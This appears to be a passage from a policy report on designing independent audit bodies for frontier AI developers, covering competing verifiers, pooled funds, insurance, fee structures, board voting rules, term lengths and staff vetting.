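The case for competition is that nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer. A single agency might settle on a poor method and keep it for years, while rival verifiers could try several at once. They would also be closer to the technology than officials, and would lose work to better firms if they didn't keep their expertise current. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that most safety expertise is now inside the developers. A market for verification would give engineers and security researchers a reason to build careers elsewhere.

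Lawmakers have taken up the idea in different forms:

- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. It failed in this year's session.
- Connecticut passed a law this spring that sets up a pilot lasting several years. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely.
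- Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.
- The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan lists with three sponsors from each party, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers in the United States.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these. It would require a company to have an IVO if, over the previous three years, its revenue exceeded $5 billion and it spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report simultaneously to the company and a new Commerce Department official at least every six months. It would examine risks from models the company uses only internally, which would have covered the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

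The bill also requires a simpler yearly audit of whether each developer in a wider group followed its own published safety rules. The IVO has the harder job of deciding whether those rules are good enough. It must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, such as contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. This standard is so loose that a verifier who wanted to keep a client could nearly always find enough benefits to justify a pass.

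To counter this pressure, the bill would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems. But the Gujarat auditors also risked disqualification for false reports, and the penalty had little effect because the regulator rarely checked their work. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might keep its licence for years before anyone noticed.

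For the yearly audit, the bill forbids developers from making payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules are sensible, but the developer would still decide whether to rehire the auditor, so the auditor would have a reason to please it. Legal protection could make the problem worse, because a developer would want the cheapest certificate that gave it that protection. Ball anticipates this and proposes safeguards against a "race to the bottom".

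Much of the support for IVOs comes from one non-profit, Fathom. Freedman runs it, Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal, and it backed SB 813. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the IVO model keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. They would be separate organisations, but the builder would still be the tester's customer.

### Letting someone else assign the auditor

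To break that tie, Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a pooled AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. It would also rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference.

Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the leading companies in 2025, that would have been $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for annual financial audits. The contribution would grow automatically with the industry. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which it could do quickly because it already has a smaller safety fund. But contributions would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked an assessment could stop contributing, even though it could not dismiss the assessor.

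The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would give a similar job to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The memo accepts that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have weakened independent agencies, and argues that Congress should therefore give federal agencies a meaningful role in overseeing private auditors.

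A federal clearinghouse could set one minimum standard for all auditors and would not depend on an industry group to get started. But the president could probably dismiss the officials in charge, and that threat might lead them to send a hostile auditor to one developer and a friendly one to another. Congress could leave them much less room for favouritism by requiring a random draw among qualified auditors, like the one Gujarat's software makes, though officials could still decide who qualified.

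ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that no healthy market of IVOs exists yet and proposes a more cautious approach. At first, government examiners would do all the work. Once enough accredited verifiers existed for a type of risk, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the final phase, a developer would have two verifiers for each type of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

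The second verifier would do much the same job as Gujarat's engineering colleges, because a lenient auditor would have to worry about what the other might find. ARI would also pass all fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of its revenue an IVO could earn from one developer. That limit would have to be high, because an IVO that earned all its income equally from three developers would get a third of its revenue from each.

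Paying twice for the same examination is expensive and qualified examiners are scarce, so ARI's plan may work best for the most dangerous risks, with occasional rechecks for the rest.

Auditors can compete without developers choosing among them. They could compete for a place on an approved list, and the standing body could assign more work to those whose results held up when a second team rechecked them. This would preserve much of what Ball and Hadfield want, including a variety of methods and a reward for expertise. It would not draw on the developer's knowledge of which auditors understand its systems. Some of that knowledge could be recovered by letting the developer object to one name in each draw, provided it publishes its reason.

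### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers rejects the IVO model and argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. A verifier that approves a careless developer may lose its licence, whereas an insurer would have to pay for any resulting accident. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to inspect thoroughly, even though the developer is its customer.

Trout tests this idea against other industries and finds that insurers have made their customers safer in some cases but not in others. The basic difficulty is moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes. Insurers can counter it by raising premiums for careless customers, refusing cover or setting conditions, and monitoring what customers do. They reduce harm overall only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard. In some markets they have underpriced risks to win customers, or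 encouraged customers to hide information that could expose them to lawsuits.

Trout would like AI developers to share a single mutual insurer, since competing insurers might undercut one another. The view that competition could make the private overseer worse is nearly the opposite of the case for competing IVOs. The law would leave out routine risks and bar a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary, because that would put no outside money at risk.

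A serious weakness is that insurers have little basis for pricing catastrophic AI risk. They lack trusted outside assessments of it, according to Freedman and Hadfield, who expect independent verification to make insurance possible. If Freedman and Hadfield are right, insurance can't replace auditors, but it could change who hires them. An insurer that might lose billions has a better reason than the developer to pick a strict auditor.

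Insurance also works poorly alongside the legal protection in SB 813 and Ball's plan. If injured people can't sue a developer for a type of harm, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and little reason to prevent that harm. And no private insurer could cover the worst outcomes that developers warn about. Insurance could add useful pressure once audits exist, but the creation of a standing body should not be delayed until it is available.

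### A budget for 120 staff

A body with its own auditors needs a steady income. No existing frontier audit body is a suitable model, but the fundraising target of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) gives a rough guide to costs. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched this non-profit in January to promote audits and help set standards for them. AVERI sought $13 million to employ 14 people for two years and had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

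That works out at about $0.46 million per person per year. At the same rate, a body with an illustrative 120 staff would cost about $56 million a year. This rate may be too low, because AVERI is a think tank that does not carry out audits, so it has less need for computing power and secure offices. INPO spends less, about $0.36 million per permanent employee, but utilities also lend it staff.

Frontier developers can easily afford to fund the body. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, one company with $100 billion in capital spending would contribute nearly the body's entire budget. Limiting the power each payer gains over the body is harder.

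The table divides the $56 million among six imaginary developers with invented shares of computing spend. Fees are in millions of dollars a year.

| Developer | Share of computing spend | Fee if all pay equally | Fee by computing spend | Jobs that fee supports | Fee by spend, capped at 25% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 9.3 | 19.5 | 42 | 13.9 |
| B | 25% | 9.3 | 13.9 | 30 | 13.9 |
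| C | 20% | 9.3 | 11.1 | 24 | 13.9 |
| D | 10% | 9.3 | 5.6 | 12 | 7.0 |
| E | 7% | 9.3 | 3.9 | 8 | 4.9 |
| F | 3% | 9.3 | 1.7 | 4 | 2.1 |

Equal fees give the smallest developers more leverage. Each fee supports 20 jobs, so F could do as much damage by leaving as A could. F also has the strongest motive to leave, because its fee is more than five times what it would be under a split by computing spend. The body might audit F leniently to keep it, or F might drop out, leaving a small but possibly reckless developer without an auditor. Equal fees would also discourage new companies from joining.

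Fees based on computing spend are fairer to small developers but give the largest ones more leverage over the body. If A left, the body would lose the money for 42 of its 120 staff. A and B, both of which it would audit, would together pay 60% of its budget. The body would also need to verify each company's spending figures, since a developer could lower its fee by understating them.

A cap of 25% reduces A's power considerably. In the table, C, D, E and F cover the money that A no longer pays, in proportion to their spending. The body would then lose 30 jobs if A left, but A, B and C could still remove three-quarters of the budget if they acted together.

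For that reason, whether a developer can refuse to pay matters more than how the body divides the cost. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar large developers from building or operating a frontier model unless they register and pay a fee. That fee would cover only the cost of registration, but Congress could use the same rule to fund audits. Developers would then owe the fees whatever the auditors found. Capped fees based on spending would be the fairest choice.

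A voluntary body would need other protection. It could ask developers to commit money for several years and pay in advance, and it could build a reserve before it publishes its first critical audit. A reserve equal to one year's budget would replace A's uncapped fee for almost three years, long enough to find other funders or cut staff gradually.

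## Dividing the board's seats and setting its terms

Fees that developers can't withhold protect an audit body's income, but its board decides how to spend it. The board will usually also approve the audit standard, hire the chief executive and settle disputes over findings. A designer has to decide how many seats each group gets, who nominates and confirms members, how many votes a decision needs and how long members serve.

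Most AI proposals don't specify how board seats would be divided or what terms members would serve. Hassabis wants the board of his proposed Standards Body to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), independent members would hold a majority, and some would be winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Hassabis has not proposed seat numbers, a voting rule or a term length.

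In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes giving every member company a seat and adding independent directors, whom the supervising agency must approve. With six developers, the board would need at least seven independent directors to outnumber them, and one more each time another developer joined.

### Rules that existing boards use

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has a by-law, *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, that requires public members to outnumber industry members. According to FINRA, brokerage firms elect seven of the ten industry members, and small, mid-size and large firms each vote for their own representatives. An AI board could likewise reserve an industry seat for smaller developers, so that the largest ones don't speak for the whole industry.

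The U.S. Code instead allows no more than three of the NRC's five commissioners to belong to the same party. Three commissioners make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so two can settle a question of reactor safety when only three are present because of absences or vacancies.

Congress was wary of the accounting profession when it designed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies. The U.S. Code requires exactly two of the board's five members to be current or former certified public accountants. If one of them chairs the board, that person must not have practised for at least five years before joining. The rule guarantees some expertise but keeps accountants in the minority. The designer of an AI audit body could likewise reserve a fixed minority of seats for people who have worked for frontier developers.

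The Global Network Initiative (GNI) comes closest to a multi-stakeholder AI board. Technology companies, civil-society groups, academics and investors use it to oversee assessments of how companies respond to government demands for users' data and requests to block content. GNI's *Governance Charter* lets each group choose its own board members.

| | FINRA | NRC | PCAOB | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
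| Seats | 12 public, 10 industry, plus the chief executive (2026) | 5 | 5 | Up to 6 company, 3 civil society, 2 academic, 1 investor, plus an independent chair |
| Who chooses members | The board chooses public members; firms elect most industry members | The president, with Senate approval | The SEC, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chair and the Treasury secretary | Each group chooses its own; the whole board nominates the chair |
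| Limit on one group | Public members must outnumber industry | At most 3 from one party | Exactly 2 accountants | Major decisions need support from every group |
| Term | 3 years | 5 years | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Term limit | 2 consecutive terms | None | 2 terms in total | Usually 2 consecutive terms; a third if the member's group agrees |

### The Global Network Initiative

GNI began in October 2008 after two years of negotiation. It had 39 members at the end of 2013, according to MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative*, and more than 100 by the time of the Global Network Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Rival companies and groups that campaign against them can evidently share a board for many years.

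Under its voting rule, a major decision, such as expelling a company or putting it under special review, needs votes from two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each group. On a board of thirteen, that means nine votes, including at least three of the six companies. The companies therefore need support from civil society, academics and the investor to pass a decision, but four of them voting together can block one. The investor can also block a decision alone, as the only member of its group.

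Under the charter, these major decisions include rulings on whether a company has complied with GNI's principles. But the charter's glossary defines compliance as a determination by the board's independent members, so it is unclear whether companies vote on one another's results.

In January 2014 GNI's board announced that the first three companies it had assessed, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, were all compliant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, had resigned three months earlier because it concluded, after the 2013 leaks about US surveillance, that the government had prevented the companies from sharing crucial information with GNI's other members. Civil society groups had seats on the board but lacked information that the companies had. An AI board could easily have the same problem if developers decide what to redact, as Anthropic did in October.

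GNI also leaves the companies a good deal of control outside the boardroom, which a balanced board can't make up for. Each company selects its assessor from an approved list and negotiates the fee, the same developer-pays arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. GNI may publish whether a company is in good standing and summarise what the company has done, but it must keep secret anything a member identifies as confidential. Until GNI has a complaints procedure, it forwards complaints about a company to that company.

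### When public members have industry ties

A public majority protects the public only if the public members are independent. The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator warns of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from the public's priorities. The board still appears to comply with its rules because the number of public seats stays the same.

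In *FINRA Governance Review* (2017), Stoltmann and Edwards expressed "significant concerns" about five of the 13 public members on FINRA's board. One was co-chief executive of the world's largest hedge fund, and others sat on the boards of companies that owned brokerage firms. The board's other members were 10 industry representatives and the chief executive, so if those five had sided with industry, industry would have had 15 of the 24 votes.

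The chairman joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry member. The predecessor reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as public in 2006, although he worked for the same insurance group throughout. By 2017 he had been on the board for about fourteen years, eleven of them as a public member, despite a limit of two three-year terms.

Stoltmann and Edwards were leaders of a bar association whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, so they were hardly neutral. Their evidence also concerns the public members' careers and shareholdings, not how they voted. But the loophole they found is real, because FINRA's by-laws forbid a public member to have a "material business relationship" with a broker without defining the term. FINRA's stricter rules for the arbitrators who settle customers' complaints would have barred the hedge-fund executive from serving as a public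 arbitrator.

An AI board would face more pressure of this kind because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Many academics who understand frontier models have consulted for a developer or received its research grants, or hold its shares. The rules should name these ties, and the body would need conflict checks to find them.

### A worked example with 15 seats

Suppose an AI audit body has 15 board members, with 5 from industry, 4 from government and 6 from the public. A majority is 8 votes, so no group has one on its own. But if three of the public members depend on developers' money, for example because developers fund their laboratories, industry can count on 8 votes. It can then approve a weak audit standard without breaking a rule, even if everyone else objects.

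An obvious response is to require 10 votes. Industry and its three allies would be two votes short. Without any government support, industry would need five of the six public members. Industry and government together have nine votes, so every decision would need at least one public member's vote.

But the higher threshold makes decisions much easier to block. Six members are now enough, so industry needs only one public ally to prevent the board from condemning a developer. All ten other members would have to agree to overrule a united industry. Government could block a decision with the help of two public members, and a president might use that power to protect a favoured company.

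The board could avoid some of this by adapting GNI's rule to require 8 votes, including those of at least 4 of the 6 public members. Requiring only 3 of the public members would not be enough, since industry has 3 allies among them.

| | 8 votes | 10 votes | 8 votes, including 4 public members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public allies industry needs to pass a decision without government | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Public allies industry needs to block a decision without government | 3 | 1 | 3 |
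| Public allies government needs to pass a decision without industry | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Public allies government needs to block a decision without industry | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The four-member requirement makes it harder for industry to pass a decision than a simple majority would, and no easier to block one. The drawback is that any three public members can stop the board from acting, even if the other twelve members agree.

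The outcome when a vote fails matters as much as the number of votes required. A 10-vote rule helps the developer if the board must vote to publish a critical audit, but it protects the auditors if the audit becomes public unless 10 members vote to withhold it. A sensible design would therefore let auditors' findings stand by default and require a large majority to suppress or change them. Routine business, such as the budget, could pass with 8 votes.

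A body that also cleared models for release would need a more careful design. Requiring 10 votes for clearance would make it hard for industry to get a dangerous model cleared, but four government members and two public members could block a model that the rest considered safe.

Vacancies can change these calculations. If three public seats are empty and a decision still needs 8 votes, the members from outside industry have only 7, so industry can block any decision by itself. Whoever appoints the public members could give industry that power by delaying the appointments.

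The PCAOB's cap on accountants suggests a more direct defence against drift, which is to limit how many members have ties to developers, whichever group they represent. The AI body could allow no more than five of its 15 members to have worked for a frontier developer or received money from one in the past five years. Three public members with such ties would then leave room for only two from industry. This rule would exclude some of the best-qualified people, but it would prevent the 5 + 3 majority.

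### Giving industry a voice without a vote

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from a research group at Oxford, proposes keeping industry out of the decisions altogether. Its panel would write scientific reports rather than audit developers, and a committee of 15 to 20 experts would lead the work. The committee could not include anyone employed by a company or government, or earning significant consulting fees from one, but it could include former employees.

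Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council that met the committee at least three times a year and commented on its drafts. A council could add a footnote to the main report if its members agreed unanimously. Working groups of 15 to 20 experts would prepare the evidence, and no more than three experts in each group could have industry ties. Two-thirds of the expert committee would have to approve each group's report.

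This arrangement suits an audit body. Auditors need developers' knowledge of how models are built, and a company can share that knowledge without voting on its own audit or a competitor's. Published comments would also let outsiders see what industry had asked for, which is harder when industry members argue in closed meetings.

This design has two drawbacks. Developers may refuse to fund or admit a body in which they have no vote, so it suits a compulsory body better than a voluntary one. It also gives government more influence if officials keep their seats. Without the five industry members, the board in the example would have 10 votes and a majority of 6, so government would need only two public allies to win instead of four. Morse and colleagues also keep officials off the expert committee, although a council of 40 governments would approve its members and could amend its main report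 by a two-thirds vote.

An audit body could compromise by letting industry members vote on the budget and general standards but not on findings about any company. This would give them a reason to take part without letting them protect one another or damage a rival.

### Who nominates and who confirms

Whoever selects the public members can undo a careful division of seats. FINRA's board appoints its own public members from a list drawn up by its nominating committee. At the time of Stoltmann and Edwards's review, that committee needed only as many public members as industry members, so a single public member who sympathised with industry could give industry a majority on it. When FINRA was founded in 2007, Massachusetts regulators objected to this system and wanted investor organisations, such as the Consumer Federation of America, to help choose the public members.

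Limiting how many political appointees can come from one party leaves a loophole, because it doesn't reserve any seats for the other party. Piper, in *Dismantling Independence*, found that nearly 40% of federal boards with party-balance rules had no Democratic members a little over a year after President Trump returned to office. Trump had dismissed Democrats and nominated no Democrats to replace them, while the Senate confirmed 12 new Republicans. The five-seat Consumer Product Safety Commission had one member left, who was still issuing safety standards.

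A president who fills every seat may still be able to get round the party limit. Feinstein and Hemel, in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), explain that a president could, in theory, choose members of the other party who share the president's views. However, Devins and Lewis, in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008), cite work by the legal scholar Daniel Ho that found that cross-party appointees are especially loyal to their own party. If Ho is right, party limits produce real disagreement on a board, as long as the president fills the seats.

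An AI board should probably separate nomination from confirmation. Scientific academies and consumer organisations could each nominate people for particular public seats, and a different authority could reject a nominee if it published its reason. To prevent the authority from keeping seats empty, nominees could take office automatically after, say, 90 days without a decision. The nominating organisations would have to disclose any money from developers, or industry could influence the choice of nominees.

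Members should also serve as individuals. Most members of GNI's board represent an institution and must resign if they leave it. That rule makes sense for a forum where organisations negotiate, but on an AI audit board an employer could use it to remove a member whose vote it disliked.

### The arithmetic of terms

Staggered terms end at different times, so nobody can replace a whole board at once. Longer terms give more protection. If one authority appoints every member and terms of *T* years end at even intervals, 1/*T* of the seats open each year, so the authority fills 4/*T* of them during a four-year presidency.

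| Length of term | Share filled in four years | Seats out of 15, one appointer | Seats out of 15, one of three equal appointers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | All | 15 | 5 |
| 5 years | 80% | 12 | 4 |
| 6 years | 67% | 10 | 3 or 4 |
| 8 years | 50% | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| 10 years | 40% | 6 | 2 |
| 14 years | 29% | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 |

If board members' terms are evenly staggered, they must be longer than eight years to keep a president who serves one four-year term from filling half the seats. They must be longer than sixteen years if the president serves two full terms. Even the 14-year terms of the Federal Reserve's governors would let a two-term president fill 57% of the seats.

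The formula overestimates how long a president takes to appoint a majority of a commission's members, because members often leave early. Devins and Lewis studied twelve federal commissions from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's and found that presidents who appointed a majority took 26 months on average. The formula predicts about 30 months with five-year terms and 42 months with seven-year terms.

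Presidents won a majority for their party much sooner, in nine or ten months on average, because they inherited some members from their own side. It took 13 or 14 months when the White House had changed parties. The delay was growing, and Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed about 20 months. Jimmy Carter at the NRC was the only case of a president never getting a party majority.

The PCAOB shows how staggered terms can fail. Congress set the first members' terms to end one at a time. But by August 2017, one of the five seats was empty, two members were serving on expired terms and a fourth had two months left, according to Clayton (2017), who chaired the SEC at the time. This let the SEC replace almost the whole board at once. It made a similar change on January 30, 2026, when it appointed a new chair and three other members, as Ho (2026) reported in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board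 Members, Marking Leadership Shift*. The SEC's chair had pushed out the board's previous head six months earlier.

The new members' terms still end in different years. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* lists 2026, 2027 and 2029 for three of them. But the staggering no longer serves its purpose, because the same authority chose all four. JD Supra notes that similar overhauls have happened before when administrations changed.

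Letting members stay after their terms expire until someone replaces them, as the PCAOB does, prevents vacancies. But the appointing authority can then replace those members at any time, so they may vote to please it. A fixed limit of a few months on these extensions would help.

### Why dividing appointments does more

Suppose three independent authorities each appoint five of the board's 15 members to staggered five-year terms, so that each authority fills one seat a year. Over four years, each would fill four seats, or 27% of the board. If a single authority appointed all 15 members, terms would have to last 15 years to limit it to the same share over four years.

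Divided appointments also work better when members resign or die in office. If all 15 members left at once, each authority could still fill only five seats, whereas a single appointer could fill the whole board, however long its terms. For the board with 5 industry, 4 government and 6 public seats, the president should therefore choose at most the four government members and have no say over the rest.

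The authorities that appoint members must be independent of one another. Three departments that all answer to the president would count as one appointer, and three organisations that all depend on developers' donations might too. Authorities that are only consulted also don't count as appointers. The SEC must consult the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary before it appoints PCAOB members, but neither can veto its choices.

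Dividing the power to appoint members also makes it harder to know whom to blame for a bad board, and members may feel loyal to whoever appointed them. These drawbacks seem smaller than the risk that one president or company could take control of the audits.

The chair needs separate protection. At the NRC, the president picks the chair and can replace them at will. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) argue that chairs of federal commissions have taken power from their colleagues, partly through control of the staff. GNI's chair must win a majority in every group as well as a majority overall. That rule is better for an AI board than the NRC's.

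### Term limits and lost expertise

Term limits remove members who have grown complacent or too close to the industry, but they also remove those who remember what a developer promised three years ago and understand why an earlier audit went wrong.

Evidence from federal commissions suggests that a board can lose more expertise through early departures than through term limits. Feinstein and Zaring found, in data on 684 current and former members of eleven commissions, that ordinary members had become more likely to leave. They believe this has weakened commissions' expertise and their ability to resist political pressure. The NRC has no term limit, yet six of the eight commissioners who left between 2010 and early 2021 resigned before their terms ended, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The NRC*.

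Long terms don't guarantee expertise. The law sets no qualifications for commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. About three-quarters of the 38 who had served by 2020 had a technical education, but only one of the four in office in early 2021 did. The American Nuclear Society found no objective way to tell whether commissioners with technical backgrounds had done the job better. Devins and Lewis (*Cornell Law Review*, 2023) studied independent agencies more broadly, using surveys of 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives. They concluded that staggered terms and party balance neither encouraged non-partisan expertise nor protected agencies from presidents.

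Most of those agencies have a single appointer, so the surveys are not evidence against dividing the power to appoint. But they suggest that a designer should require expertise directly, for example by reserving three of the six public seats for people who have built or tested advanced AI systems.

Terms of ten years or more would be particularly awkward in AI, because technical knowledge goes out of date quickly and few researchers would give up their careers for so long. Very short terms are no better. The two-year terms that Morse and colleagues propose would suit a panel that writes yearly reports, but members of an audit body who served only two years might leave before they could check whether a developer had fixed a serious problem.

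With divided appointments, a single six-year term would be reasonable. Members would have time to learn the job and follow up on audits, and they wouldn't need to please anyone to win a second term. With 15 seats, two or three members would leave each year. They could stay on for a few months as non-voting advisers while their successors learned the open cases.

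## Hiring and vetting the staff

The board depends on its staff to find out what a developer is doing. Most people who could do that job work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, people who can test frontier models properly will be a new regulator's scarcest resource.

The US government's testing institute, CAISSI, has struggled to fill even its top job. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him before he had finished the entry paperwork, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, came from government science and resigned within months. In November CAISSI still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

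An audit body that refused to hire anyone who had worked in the industry would have few staff who know how a frontier model is built. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. An audit body will also have to recruit from AI developers, and then end or limit its recruits' ties to them.

### Skills and numbers

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine high-risk settings and matched skills to each part of an AI audit. Compliance auditors can examine how a developer manages risk, and security professionals can test its defences against theft. Machine-learning engineers can run standard benchmarks. Adversarial tests, which try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, need those engineers to work with specialists in the relevant danger, such as biologists. Social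 scientists can study a model's effects on its users.

Intensive tests of a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body that audits developers directly would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. They estimated this by scaling the number of audit staff at American agencies to the AI industry's revenue, then about $25 billion a year.

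| Field | Audit staff at the public body | Staff if scaled to the AI industry | Share who are technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |

The results range from 100 to 2,000, which is too wide for setting a budget, and Stein and colleagues call the method simplistic. Revenue is also a poor guide to the workload, which depends more on the number of developers, models and threats. The share of technical staff is more useful. If 70% of the 120 staff in the earlier budget example were specialists, the body would have 84, enough for seven teams of 12. Testing everything at once would take about twenty teams for six developers with three or four serious threats each, so the body would have to test the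 worst threats first. For surges in work, Stein and colleagues suggest a reserve of accredited outside experts with contracts prepared in advance.

### What the work pays

CAISSI's parent agency, NIST (2025), offered between $120,579 and $195,200 for a technical post in Washington or San Francisco. A 2026 notice from CAISI, as the institute was then called, cited a "severe shortage of candidates". Britain pays most of its technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*. Almost half of the top salary is a special allowance added to ordinary civil-service pay.

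*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, puts the ceiling on federal pay at around $250,000, which it calls a fraction of what companies offer even to median AI talent. CAISI's budget also limits how many people it can hire. According to ABC News, it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That would support about 22 staff at AVERI's cost per person.

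A non-profit would not be bound by the federal pay ceiling, but its budget would still limit salaries. Paying 84 specialists an average of $300,000 would take $25 million, or 45% of the $56 million in the earlier example. At an average of $500,000, they would take 75%, leaving too little for computing power and other staff. The body therefore can't compete on pay and has to offer something else. In its job advert, the British institute promises early access to several developers' models, freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish. A single developer would find it hard to match that access.

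### Four ways to staff the body

Career employees are the safest people to trust with a verdict. The body can make them sell their shares, and they remember what each developer promised in earlier audits. But their knowledge of how developers work goes out of date, and in a government agency they are exposed to political pressure. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). According to CAISSI's job notice, recruits may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. An official who disliked an examiner's findings could withhold that certification.

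Experts on loan from developers would bring the most current knowledge. INPO relies on engineers lent by utilities, who return having seen how other plants solve problems. In AI, a returning engineer would know competitors' secrets. Engineers on loan would also depend on the developer that lent them for their next promotion. They could help design tests and train auditors, but they shouldn't see another developer's confidential records or vote on a finding.

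Academics on leave have careers that don't depend on a product launch. Federal agencies can borrow them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and CAISI also takes guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. But developers fund some university laboratories and hire their students, and an academic usually goes home after a year or two. Borrowed experts can also attract suspicion when the public doesn't know who supports them. Ben Buchanan, a borrowed expert and former White House adviser, had to defend his appointment in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, saying he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. An audit body should publish who pays each borrowed expert.

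Contractors can be hired quickly to supply a rare skill for a few weeks. But they may also have developers as clients, and they take what they learn with them when they leave. Stein and colleagues point out that private auditors don't always share what they know, and propose giving the public body a right to the auditors' information. The break-ins during Irregular's tests are a reason to inspect a contractor's security before giving it access to a dangerous model.

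A sensible mix would have career employees lead every audit and make every judgement, with the other three groups supplying methods and extra hands.

### Vetting a candidate

The order of the checks matters, because the early ones are cheap and the later ones depend on what they turn up.

1. **Employment and funding history.** The candidate lists every employer, client and funder of the past five years, and the body confirms the list with them. It also asks for any agreement that limits what the candidate may say about a former employer.

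2. **Shares.** The candidate discloses everything whose value depends on a developer, and sells it before seeing any developer's confidential information. This includes unvested equity, which employees receive only if they stay for a set time. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety two months before any of his shares vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. Someone who left three months later might have had a great deal to gain. The body should read the leaving agreement as well, in case shares continue to vest afterwards. Donated shares need a separate question. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, moved an Anthropic stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. A gift ends the donor's personal profit, but donors who still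 direct the money may want it to grow. They should have the charity sell the shares or give up their say over them.

3. **Family and grants.** A partner's job or shares can create the same conflict as the candidate's own. So can a research grant from a foundation whose wealth consists of a developer's stock.

4. **Security clearance.** Stein and colleagues recommend clearance for anyone who examines the inner workings of highly capable models. The British institute requires a basic check for everyone and prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check. A 2025 advert for a more sensitive post required at least two years' residence in Britain, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. A clearance tests whether someone is likely to leak secrets and tells the body nothing about commercial bias. It also lets the government veto staff, so an independent body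 should record every refusal and report the number each year.

5. **Recusal.** The body writes down which developers and subjects the person may not work on, and for how long. Two years would be reasonable for a former employer. Nobody should ever judge a system that they helped to build.

6. **Repeated checks.** CAISSI's technical staff file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and then every year. An audit body should require the first report before access begins. Staff should also report any approach from a developer's recruiters on the day it happens.

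The requirement to sell shares is the hardest of these rules to enforce fairly. Employees of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, and selling a large holding brings a heavy tax bill. Federal law lets officials who must sell investments postpone the tax, but employees of a private non-profit would get that relief only if Congress extended it to them.

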